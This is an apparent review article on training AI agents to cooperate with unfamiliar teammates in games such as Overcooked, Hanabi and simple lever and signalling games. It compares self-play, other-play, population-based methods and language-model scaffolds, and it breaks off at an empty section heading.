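# Language-model agents that anticipate their teammates, and why trained cooperation depends on varied training teammates

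## Working with a teammate one has never met

Cooperative artificial intelligence is the study of agents that work with others towards a shared goal. An agent is any program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its teammates may be copies of it, programs from a different developer, or people. Much of the research concerns agents that first meet their teammates when the task begins, without having practised together or agreed who does what. People manage this routinely. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, gave the example of strangers in a park who see a cyclist fall. Somebody has to call an ambulance and somebody has to check the cyclist's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or who has first-aid training.

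Developers build agents to work with unfamiliar teammates in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays the task many times and learns to favour behaviour that earned reward. How well it works with a new teammate depends heavily on the teammates it had in training. The other is to use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, which reads a description of the task and chooses what to do without having practised it.

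### The game and its score

Researchers write a two-player cooperative task as a game with five parts, $\langle S, A, T, R, H \rangle$, in the notation of *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025). $S$ is the set of states. In a kitchen task, for example, a state records where both cooks stand, what they hold and what is in each pot. $A$ is the set of actions open to each player. Both players act at every time step $t$, and their actions form a joint action, the pair $(a_t, a'_t)$. The transition function $T$ gives the next state from the current state and the joint action. $R$ gives the reward, a single number that both players receive, and $H$ is the length of an episode, one complete play of the game.

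A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed. Its observations can include everything that has happened so far in the episode, so a policy with a memory can treat two teammates differently without any further training. Put an agent with policy $\pi$ beside a teammate with policy $\pi'$, and their return is the total reward the pair earns in an episode, averaged over chance:

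$$J(\pi, \pi') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t, a'_t)\right]$$

An agent's score is therefore defined only with a particular teammate. The best response to a fixed teammate policy $\pi'$ is the policy $\pi$ that maximizes $J(\pi, \pi')$. The best response to a population of teammates maximizes the average score over that population, which can mean doing worse with some of them than a specialist would.

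Working with a stranger is difficult because many tasks have several good but incompatible solutions. Each solution is a convention, meaning that it works only if both teammates follow it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) built a kitchen around the same difficulty, with three possible salads that each need one ingredient from each cook. Two cooks who choose the same salad can serve it, but if they choose different ones, they end up with a plate of mismatched vegetables, however competent each of them is.

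### Self-play, cross-play and two kinds of stranger

Self-play means training or testing an agent with a copy of itself, and the resulting return is $J(\pi, \pi)$. Cross-play means testing agents with teammates that were trained or built independently. The returns for all pairings of $m$ agents form an $m \times m$ table, which Sriraman and colleagues call the cross-play matrix. The diagonal holds the self-play returns. When the off-diagonal entries are far lower, the agents have probably learned conventions that only their own copies follow, a common failing of agents trained in self-play.

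Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, posed zero-shot coordination as a problem for the people who design agents. For example, several firms might make self-driving cars that will have to deal with each other in traffic. The firms may agree in advance on a learning algorithm, but they cannot coordinate the strategies it produces. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, spell out how to test such an algorithm. Each player trains a full team with it, keeps one member and discards the rest. The kept agents then play a single episode together.

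In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) list three assumptions that define ad hoc teamwork: the players have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the agent cannot change how its teammates work, and all of them pursue a common objective, though some may also have other aims. To compare two agents, Stone and colleagues proposed drawing a team that already does the task to some minimum standard and replacing a randomly chosen member with each agent in turn. The agent with the higher total score over many teams and tasks is the better ad hoc teammate. In a two-player game, this means pairing each agent with the same held-out teammates, which are teammates it did not encounter in training.

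The difference matters because a policy that is ideal for one problem can be worthless for the other, as a small game from Hu and colleagues shows. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn nothing unless they pull the same one. Nine of the levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two designers preparing agents for zero-shot coordination should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out, and their agents then earn 0.9 points. If the teammate instead comes from a pool of self-play agents, each of which settled on one of the nine identical levers during training, the 0.9 lever earns nothing. Treutlein and colleagues observe that the best response is then to pick at random among the nine, which succeeds one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11 points.

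Papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards. Jha and colleagues use "zero-shot coordination" only for agents that the same algorithm produced from different random starting points, and "ad hoc teamplay" when the algorithms differ. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) apply "zero-shot coordination" to play with any unseen teammate, and their test teammates are hand-written scripts. Under the strict definition, a language model paired with a person is doing ad hoc teamwork, even if the paper calls it zero-shot coordination.

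### Overcooked

Most of the experiments take place in one simulated kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, adapted it from the video game Overcooked and kept only onions, dishes and soup. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, so a return of 200 means ten soups delivered in an episode, which usually lasts 400 steps.

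At each step a player moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. In the version that *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes, the pot starts cooking automatically once it holds three onions, and if both players try to enter the same square, neither moves. A player can carry only one item at a time. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) points out that the pair therefore has to coordinate at two levels, avoiding both collisions and duplicated work, such as both players fetching a dish when only one soup is cooking.

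Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, each with its own difficulty.

| Layout | The kitchen | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | Staying out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas that share the pots; one is better placed for onions, the other for deliveries | Each player taking the work that is short from its side |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop between the bottom left and top right corners | Agreeing on a direction of travel |
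| Forced Coordination | A counter with onions and dishes on one side, pots and serving area on the other | Handing items across, since neither player can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a long central counter | Passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round |

The same return can reflect different amounts of cooperation on different layouts. In Forced Coordination, even an excellent player scores zero if its teammate never hands over an onion. On other layouts, a player can score without any cooperation. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person playing alone in Cramped Room could score roughly 220 points in about 1,200 steps, or about 73 per standard episode, and a fast program could presumably do better. A modest return there may therefore come from one player doing all the work.

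*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) still reports separate results for each of the five kitchens, first in cross-play and then with human proxies.

### Human proxies

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many studies instead use a human proxy, a model that imitates recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and recorded pairs of them playing in each layout. They discarded very weak games, which left between 12 and 17 per layout. They split each game into two single-player records, each listing the situations a player faced and the action the player took in each.

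The next step is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a classification problem. A small neural network receives 64 numbers that describe the situation, including the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest pot in each stage of cooking. It outputs a probability for each of the six actions, and training adjusts it until it gives high probability to the action the person took. Carroll and colleagues divided the recordings into two groups and trained a separate model on each. They made one model available for training agents and held back the other, called the proxy, for testing, because an agent tested with the model it had trained with would already be familiar with its teammate.

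The proxies are rough copies of people. Some got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into the other player, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that forces a random action after three steps in the same position. When paired with themselves, most proxies scored about as much as an average human in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much less in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The proxies also don't learn during a game, whereas the real players in the same study worked out the habits of an awkward teammate and stepped around it. A good return with a proxy is fair evidence about play with a somewhat inflexible human on the first three layouts, and weaker evidence on the other two.

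### How a language model plays

A language model produces text and the kitchen game accepts moves, so developers write a scaffold to translate between them. This is a program around the model that supplies its prompts, memory and checks and carries out its choices. In a worked example from *ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, the scaffold converts the game's internal grid into sentences that list the coordinates of the dispensers, the pot and the serving area, what each player holds (one onion) and what is in the pot (nothing).

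The model also receives the rules and a list of skills, which are named actions of several steps, such as "put an onion in the pot". The prompt in *CollabBench* (2026) includes skills for picking up a dish, filling it and delivering the soup, and does not allow movement commands. The model replies with one skill, often after a written analysis of the scene. A controller, usually an ordinary path-finding routine, then works out the individual moves. When the skill ends, the scaffold describes the new state and the model chooses again.

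Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, model this as two policies. A high-level policy chooses a skill $\psi$ from a library $\Psi$, and a low-level policy chooses each move given $\psi$ and the current observation. A separate rule determines when the skill ends.

In *ProAgent*, the controller finds another route when the teammate blocks the way, without consulting the language model. In a kitchen like Cramped Room, where collisions are the main difficulty, part of the score therefore comes from the controller's path-finding. Such tests mostly measure the model on whether it picks the right job at the right moment.

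### Reactive and proactive agents

An agent often has to look ahead to pick the right job. For example, in a kitchen with one pot holding two onions, a teammate may be walking towards the pot with the third while the agent stands nearby with empty hands.

A reactive agent chooses its action based on the current state. The pot is one onion short, so the agent goes to get one. When it returns, the pot is already full and cooking, and it has to put the onion down before it can pick up a dish. A more patient reactive agent might wait until it sees a finished soup before going for a dish. If that trip takes eight steps, the soup blocks the pot for eight steps, and the same delay recurs with every soup.

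A proactive agent predicts the teammate's next action and plans around it. The third onion will go in, the pot will start, and the soup will be ready 20 steps after that. The agent fetches a dish in the meantime and is standing at the pot when the soup is done. (Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, use "proactive" of assistants that offer help unasked, for example by proposing to schedule a meeting after an email mentions one, which is a different matter.)

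Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to reason about what another agent believes, intends or will do. An agent in the kitchen can use a fairly modest form of it. The agent sees the teammate's moves but not the skill behind them, so it keeps an estimate, called a belief, of what the teammate intends or is doing. Goel and colleagues define the belief as a probability for each skill in the library, given everything the agent has observed so far. A language model can instead state its belief in words. The prompt in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has one field for the teammate's inferred current skill and another for the agent's own action.

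The agent's belief about its teammate has to cover more than the next few steps. Once the teammate has dropped its onion in the pot, its hands are empty and it may also go for a dish, which would waste one of the two trips. If the teammate turns away before it reaches the pot, the soup doesn't start cooking, and the agent is holding a dish when the pot still needs an onion.

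## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with others

An agent trained in self-play can fail with an unfamiliar teammate for two reasons. It may have learned a convention that the teammate does not follow. Or the teammate may lead it into situations it never met in training, where it acts badly even though their ways of dividing the work are compatible. These problems have different remedies, but the early experiments could not fully separate them.

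### The first tests with people

Carroll and colleagues trained some Overcooked agents in self-play and others with a behaviour-cloned model of human players. They then paired each agent with a human proxy that neither group had trained with. The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies, but with the proxy they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agents trained with the human model did much better. The proxy's clumsy play explains only part of the self-play agents' drop, because another agent that had practised with the proxy also scored far higher with it than they did.

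Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model beat the self-play agents on three layouts and roughly matched the best of them on the other two. Its overall lead over self-play was significant (p = .01), but Carroll and colleagues had excluded games in which the person mostly got in the agent's way to see how it would react. With those games included, the lead fell just short of significance (p = .06). So the effect was weaker with people than with proxies, probably because people learned to work around the agents.

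In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually allowed for travel in only one direction on a given part of the task, and kept colliding with a person until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot, so when a person filled the bottom pot, they stood waiting for a soup from the top one.

The collisions look like a clash of conventions. The waiting is harder to classify, because an agent that always used the top pot might almost never have seen the bottom one full. Carroll and colleagues considered whether unfamiliar states could explain their results as a whole. Their human model behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so practising with it exposes an agent to more states, whether or not it resembles a person. They thought this unlikely to be the main cause, partly because planning programs, which can work out a move in any state, also did badly with the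 proxy. But much of the planner's drop in performance seemed to come from its assumption that its teammate would move optimally, when human play is far slower.

### Arbitrary conventions

The lever game from Hu and colleagues isolates the problem of conventions. Both players make a single choice at the same time, so no teammate can lead an agent into an unfamiliar state.

In self-play, one learning process controls both players. Suppose that early in training both happen to pull lever 4, one of the nine worth 1 point, slightly more often than the others. Lever 4 then yields a slightly higher average score, so training makes both players choose it more often, which raises its average score further. Eventually both always pull it and score 1 point. Another run might settle on lever 7, and agents from the two runs would score nothing together. Nothing in self-play favors the 0.9 lever, because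 a pair that can coordinate on any lever scores more with one worth 1.

The 0.9 lever is the safe choice for strangers, even under weak assumptions. If the teammate pulls it with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random among the other nine, pulling it earns $0.9q$ on average, while pulling any other lever earns $(1-q)/9$. The 0.9 lever is better whenever $q$ exceeds about 0.11.

Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, steers agents towards choices like this one. It relies on the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any shuffle of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, other-play looks for

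$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the teammate's policy after a random relabelling. A pair that has settled on lever 4 scores 0.11 on average, because the relabelling leaves the teammate on lever 4 one time in nine. A pair that pulls the 0.9 lever still scores 0.9, since that lever has no equivalent to swap with. In practice, the programmer gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every episode and otherwise runs ordinary self-play. Across 30 runs of the lever game, agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with teammates they hadn't trained with.

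Hu and colleagues also tried other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or number. The maximum score is 25. The colours are interchangeable, so the researchers used colour swaps as the symmetries. Their basic self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their own training teammates and 2.52 with separately trained ones. In one pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its teammate took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play. It also raised the cross-play score of a stronger version, which learned to predict whether each card was playable, from 17.65 to 22.07.

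Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. That particular self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with other runs of the same program, so a good cross-play score did not guarantee that an agent would play well with people.

Other-play needs a list of the symmetries in advance, which is easy to write for the colours of cards but much harder for a messy task. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn the symmetries instead. Agents trained with 11 learned symmetries averaged 23.59 in Hanabi when paired with transformed copies of themselves.

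Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, avoid the list altogether. They use a game in which each player chooses one of three actions and both receive the payoff where their choices meet:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Agents trained through self-play settle on either the first or the second action and earn 2 with copies of themselves. In a large population of such agents, half the cross-play pairings earn 2 and the other half lose 2, so the average return is 0, which is less than the 1 guaranteed by the third action.

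Training algorithms commonly add a small bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the agent's choices. Forkel and colleagues made the bonus much larger. They proved that, for policies stored as a table of probabilities, training can converge to only one policy if the bonus is large enough. That policy must treat equivalent actions alike, because otherwise relabelling those actions would give a second policy that training could converge to. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action, which removes most of the randomness. In the three-action game, agents from different runs became compatible once the weight on the bonus passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

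In Hanabi, a bonus weight of 0.05 gave almost perfect cross-play between runs, better than earlier methods designed for cross-play. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to bring every run to the same policy made that policy extremely poor.

Most of these cross-play scores come from repeated runs of a single program, whereas zero-shot coordination is supposed to work between programs that different people wrote. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated runs are an adequate substitute, using other-play in Yokai. They varied coding details such as the network type and learning schedule, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with other runs of the same version and 4.85 with different versions. This supports using repeated runs for one method in one game, with variations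 that a single team chose.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that language models can also settle on arbitrary signals that other models interpret differently, even though language models do not learn the game by self-play.

### Why self-play works better in competition

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but it is weaker in cooperative games. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If an agent falls into a habit, its opponent earns reward by exploiting it, so the agent has to change. Jha and colleagues describe this as a continuous curriculum of varied experience.

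In a cooperative game, by contrast, training with copies of themselves discourages agents from trying other strategies. Jha and colleagues give the example of a small grid on which two players earn a reward only when they stand on different green squares. Suppose the red player has learned to go up and the blue player to go down. If red tries going down, both arrive at the same square and earn nothing, so red learns not to go down. Neither player then gets much practice with a teammate that prefers the opposite arrangement, even though that arrangement would earn the same reward.

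Wrongly assuming that a human will play well also does more harm in cooperative games than in competitive ones. Carroll and colleagues give an example of a competitive game in which an agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its human opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the agent counts on a sensible teammate and expects 8 points, but the human makes the wrong move and both get 1.

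### Unfamiliar situations

Once two agents have a routine that works, they also stop visiting most of the kitchen's possible states. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) noticed that trained Overcooked agents could fail when somebody left irrelevant dishes on the counters. They wrote tests in which the right move is obvious to a person, such as taking over the work when the teammate stands still. No agent they trained with reinforcement learning scored above 65%, even though these agents had practised with models of human players rather than copies of themselves.

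Starting training episodes from positions in recorded human games improved the agents' test scores, but their average return with a separate set of simulated teammates stayed the same or fell. Average return can therefore miss the kind of failure that a new teammate is likely to cause.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates this cause with a game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always read the answer from the bulb without any prior agreement. The pair gains 10 points if he guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Ten pairs trained by self-play still failed when their members were swapped, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed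 buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind by training ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with varied starting states. They first had the second group's agents play in every pairing and saved every tenth state. Each of these agents then trained only with its own copy, starting each episode from a randomly chosen saved state. The researchers refreshed the saved states over ten rounds and kept the total amount of training the same.

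| Layout | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary self-play: cross-play | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the gap between self-play and cross-play returns, and that the original Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. The case is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. In Counter Circuit it fell from 104 to 44. In Coordination Ring, cross-play returns doubled, but the gap fell only from 118 to 71. Players in that layout have to agree on a direction of travel, so a real clash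 of conventions may well account for some of the remaining gap.

These figures may also be a favourable case for coverage, because the stored states came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test. A person or an unrelated program could create situations that none of those games contained. The shared starting positions might also have led the agents towards similar habits, although no two of them ever trained together.

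The near-perfect cross-play in Cramped Room does not mean that the agents could play well with people. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released and put plates on several counters. Even in Cramped Room, the agents stalled in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they had learned every step needed to make another soup. Ten training runs of one algorithm can produce agents with much the same routine, and pairing those agents with each other then doesn't reveal the weaknesses they share.

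### A kitchen where coverage is not enough

Gessler and colleagues designed a replacement, OvercookedV2, that makes players depend on information from each other. Each player sees only the area around it, the recipe changes at random, and in the new layouts only one player can see which recipe is wanted. Players can lose points for wrong deliveries, so returns can be negative.

The layouts come in three types, each with a simpler and a harder version. In Grounded Coordination, the informed player can give up some reward to press a button that shows its teammate the recipe. Test-Time Protocol has no such button, but both players learn whether a delivery was correct and could use that feedback to develop a code. Demo Cook has neither the button nor the feedback, so the informed player has to show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

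The table gives average cross-play returns. It includes fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions.

| Layout | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
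| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Self-play agents earned well over 100 points with their own copies in these layouts by using private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. This let them avoid losing points for pressing the button. Unfamiliar teammates didn't understand the signals, and the agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. Varied starting states helped a lot in the simple Demo Cook layout, where a teammate's choice of ingredient can be understood without a code. They helped little in the layouts where a pair needs a code, and cross-play returns there stayed below zero.

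Other-play improved most of the scores, but it requires known symmetries. Overcooked has no single set of symmetries that holds for every layout, so Gessler and colleagues had to choose which ingredients to treat as interchangeable. Fictitious co-play was the only method with a positive average score in every layout, though its average never exceeded 46 and was the lowest of the four methods in Demo Cook.

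### Training with one teammate, testing with another

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the mismatch between training and testing in terms of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that make up an episode. Self-play maximizes the average return over trajectories that $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ produce together. Replacing $\pi^2$ with an independently trained $\hat{\pi}^2$ changes the trajectories, so $\pi^1$ is tested on ones it wasn't optimized for. These may contain states it has never seen, or familiar signals with a different meaning.

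Training with copies is sometimes enough to prepare agents for new teammates. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that, in a domain with mixed teams, ordinary independent learners coped with new teammates as well as agents trained with a changing set of teammates did. This result would be expected in a game with few competing conventions, where a copy behaves much as a competent stranger would.

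An agent can still recover from a mismatch in conventions if it has learned to find out which one its teammate uses. In a 16-round game from Ni and colleagues, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four letters. Bob gains a point for a correct guess, loses one for a wrong guess, and scores zero if he passes. There are 24 ways to match the numbers to the letters one to one. If Bob applies the wrong code, he will be right about a quarter of the time on average and lose half a point per round, which is worse than always passing. But the game reveals the number after every round, so a more flexible Bob could pass at first, learn Alice's code and then use it. In self-play with a single Alice, Bob has no reason to learn this skill, because her code never changes.

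Running self-play several times does not reliably produce varied teammates. Teiletche and colleagues ran five experiments, each with four separately trained policies, in a task that required players to meet at one of four landmarks. The policies together favoured all four landmarks in only one experiment, and in another all four policies chose the west one. In Overcooked, their self-play pairs mostly put onions in the pot and rarely fetched a dish or picked up the soup, so an agent trained with them would seldom see a teammate do either of those last two tasks.

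## Training against a population of varied teammates

If practice with one teammate leaves an agent unprepared for others, an obvious remedy is to practise with many. Researchers usually do this in two stages. They first build a training population of $K$ teammates with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ and freeze them, so that these teammates learn nothing more. They then train one agent to earn the highest average return over the population:

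$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

The training program draws a teammate for each episode without identifying it to the agent. Unlike a copy in self-play, a frozen teammate never changes, so the agent has to do all the adapting.

Suppose the population for Coordination Ring has one cook who always travels clockwise and one who always travels anticlockwise. An agent that always goes clockwise does well in only half its episodes. An agent with a memory can watch for a few steps and then follow the teammate's direction, which earns a good return with both. The formula rewards this flexibility, but only for differences that the population contains. The main methods vary mostly in how they produce those differences.

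### Different runs and different levels of skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random seed, which sets the starting values of its network. Separate runs can settle on different conventions. From each run they kept three checkpoints, or saved copies: the untrained agent, the agent at about half its final score, and the finished agent. This gave them 96 teammates of varying skill from 32 training runs.

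Agents did much worse when trained without the early checkpoints. When paired with a human proxy, agents trained on the full population made 10.6 deliveries per episode, while those trained only with finished teammates made 4.7. When paired with untrained teammates, they made 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. The number of runs mattered less. Agents trained on four runs with their checkpoints made 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, and using 128 runs raised this only to 10.8. A dozen teammates of mixed skill therefore prepared an agent much better than 32 experts did. The agents had probably lacked experience with slow or clumsy teammates more than experience with rival conventions.

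The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute episodes on the five standard layouts with a series of different agents, and after every second episode said which of the last two agents they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a behaviour-cloned human model (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, although its lead over the agent trained with the human model was narrow (p = .047).

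The recorded games suggest why. People spent much of their time standing still, which fully trained self-play agents seldom do, so an agent trained only with those agents had little experience of idle teammates. The fictitious co-play agent also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Favouring one pot had also left Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents waiting at the wrong pot.

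The human model was a fairly weak baseline, however, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout and set aside half the data for the test proxy. Their result shows that training with varied artificial teammates can work better than training with a model built from a little human data. They suggested combining the two approaches.

### Rewarding teammates for acting differently

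Separate training runs differ only by luck. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore trained the teammates together and paid them to differ. Each teammate still plays with a copy of itself, but it also earns a bonus for the entropy of the population's average policy:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \bar{\pi}(a \mid s)\log \bar{\pi}(a \mid s), \qquad \bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(a \mid s)$$

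The program replaces the reward $R$ at each step with $R - \alpha \log \bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An action that the population rarely takes in that situation earns a larger bonus.

A weakness of the bonus is that it can reward random behaviour as much as it rewards teammates with different habits. Suppose two teammates can only go left or right. If both always go left, the entropy is 0. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, their average policy is an even split, with an entropy of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If each tosses a coin at every step, the entropy is also 0.69. The population that Zhao and colleagues trained contained some erratic behaviour, such as a cook who threw an onion into a random spot.

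They also changed how often the agent meets each teammate. An agent that earns 200 points with one teammate and nothing with another averages 100, which beats an agent that earns 90 with both. Maximizing the plain average can therefore produce an agent that gives up on difficult teammates. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues ranked the teammates from 1 for the one the agent currently scores best with to $K$ for the one it scores worst with, and drew teammate $k$ with probability

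$$p(\pi_k) = \frac{\text{rank}_k^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\text{rank}_j^{\,\beta}}$$

With five teammates and $\beta = 1$, the hardest teammate appears in one third of episodes and the easiest in one fifteenth. The difficulty ranking changes as the agent improves.

When paired with a human proxy, the resulting agent outscored fictitious co-play on all five layouts, with five training runs to fictitious co-play's ten. Removing either the entropy bonus or the special sampling lowered its scores. When paired with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, it had the highest average score of the methods tested, about the same as pairs of humans. It also carried soup in both directions around the Coordination Ring layout, depending on where the person stood. For self-play agents paired with people, Zhao and colleagues used scores from Carroll and colleagues' earlier study, so that comparison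 involves two groups of participants.

### Looking for teammates that do not fit together

An entropy bonus can reward differences between teammates that don't affect cooperation. For example, two cooks may take different routes to the pot but do the same job, so an agent that works well with one would work well with the other. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) instead measures diversity by cross-play, the score teammates get when paired with each other. A new teammate that scores well with an existing one adds little to the population. One that scores well with a copy of itself but badly with every existing teammate follows a new convention.

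Their method, CoMeDi, builds the population one teammate at a time. For each candidate $\pi$ it finds $\pi_j$, the existing teammate with which the candidate scores best, and maximizes

$$J(\pi, \pi) - \alpha\, J(\pi, \pi_j) + \beta\, J_M(\pi, \pi_j)$$

The first two terms reward a high score in self-play and a low score in cross-play. On their own, they encourage sabotage. For example, a cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game and check whether its teammate picks it up. A copy of the cook will pick it up, and the two then cook normally. If the teammate leaves the plate, which indicates cross-play, the cook ruins the game. This lowers the cross-play score without producing a new way of cooking.

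The term $J_M$ removes the incentive to sabotage. In what Sarkar and colleagues call mixed play, an episode begins with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switches without warning to self-play. Only the reward after the switch counts. A cook that sabotages the game when its plate is ignored now risks ruining an episode in which it would soon be rewarded for cooperating.

They tested this in a small game in which two players move on a line of five spots and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games. With $\beta = 0.5$, no player did, and the new convention earned a perfect score in self-play. With $\beta = 1$, however, the new convention matched the first one in 24% of cross-play games.

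The CoMeDi agent trains in self-play while also imitating the moves of every teammate in the population, rather than learning a plain best response. In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 with it, 3.25 with an expert human and 2.08 with a self-play agent. Twenty of them followed the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, more than any other. The other five mostly followed one of two later conventions, and nobody kept to a single convention throughout. The extra conventions therefore seem to have helped with a minority of players and with the moments when the rest departed from their usual routine. The study did not compare CoMeDi with fictitious co-play or maximum-entropy training.

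COLE also looks for incompatibility, but does so while the agent is improving. *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (2023) reports that an agent can keep failing with particular members of its population as training goes on. In each round, COLE estimates how much every strategy contributes to cooperation across the population. One version uses the Shapley value, a game-theoretic measure of what a member adds, on average, to the groups it could join. The extended paper, *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), explains that COLE then trains a new strategy on a mixture weighted towards teammates with whom cooperation fails, along with some self-play. The new strategy joins the population before the next round.

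COLE outperformed earlier methods in its own Overcooked tests. It handles only two players, and the Shapley calculation needs to become more efficient.

### The older methods in recent tests

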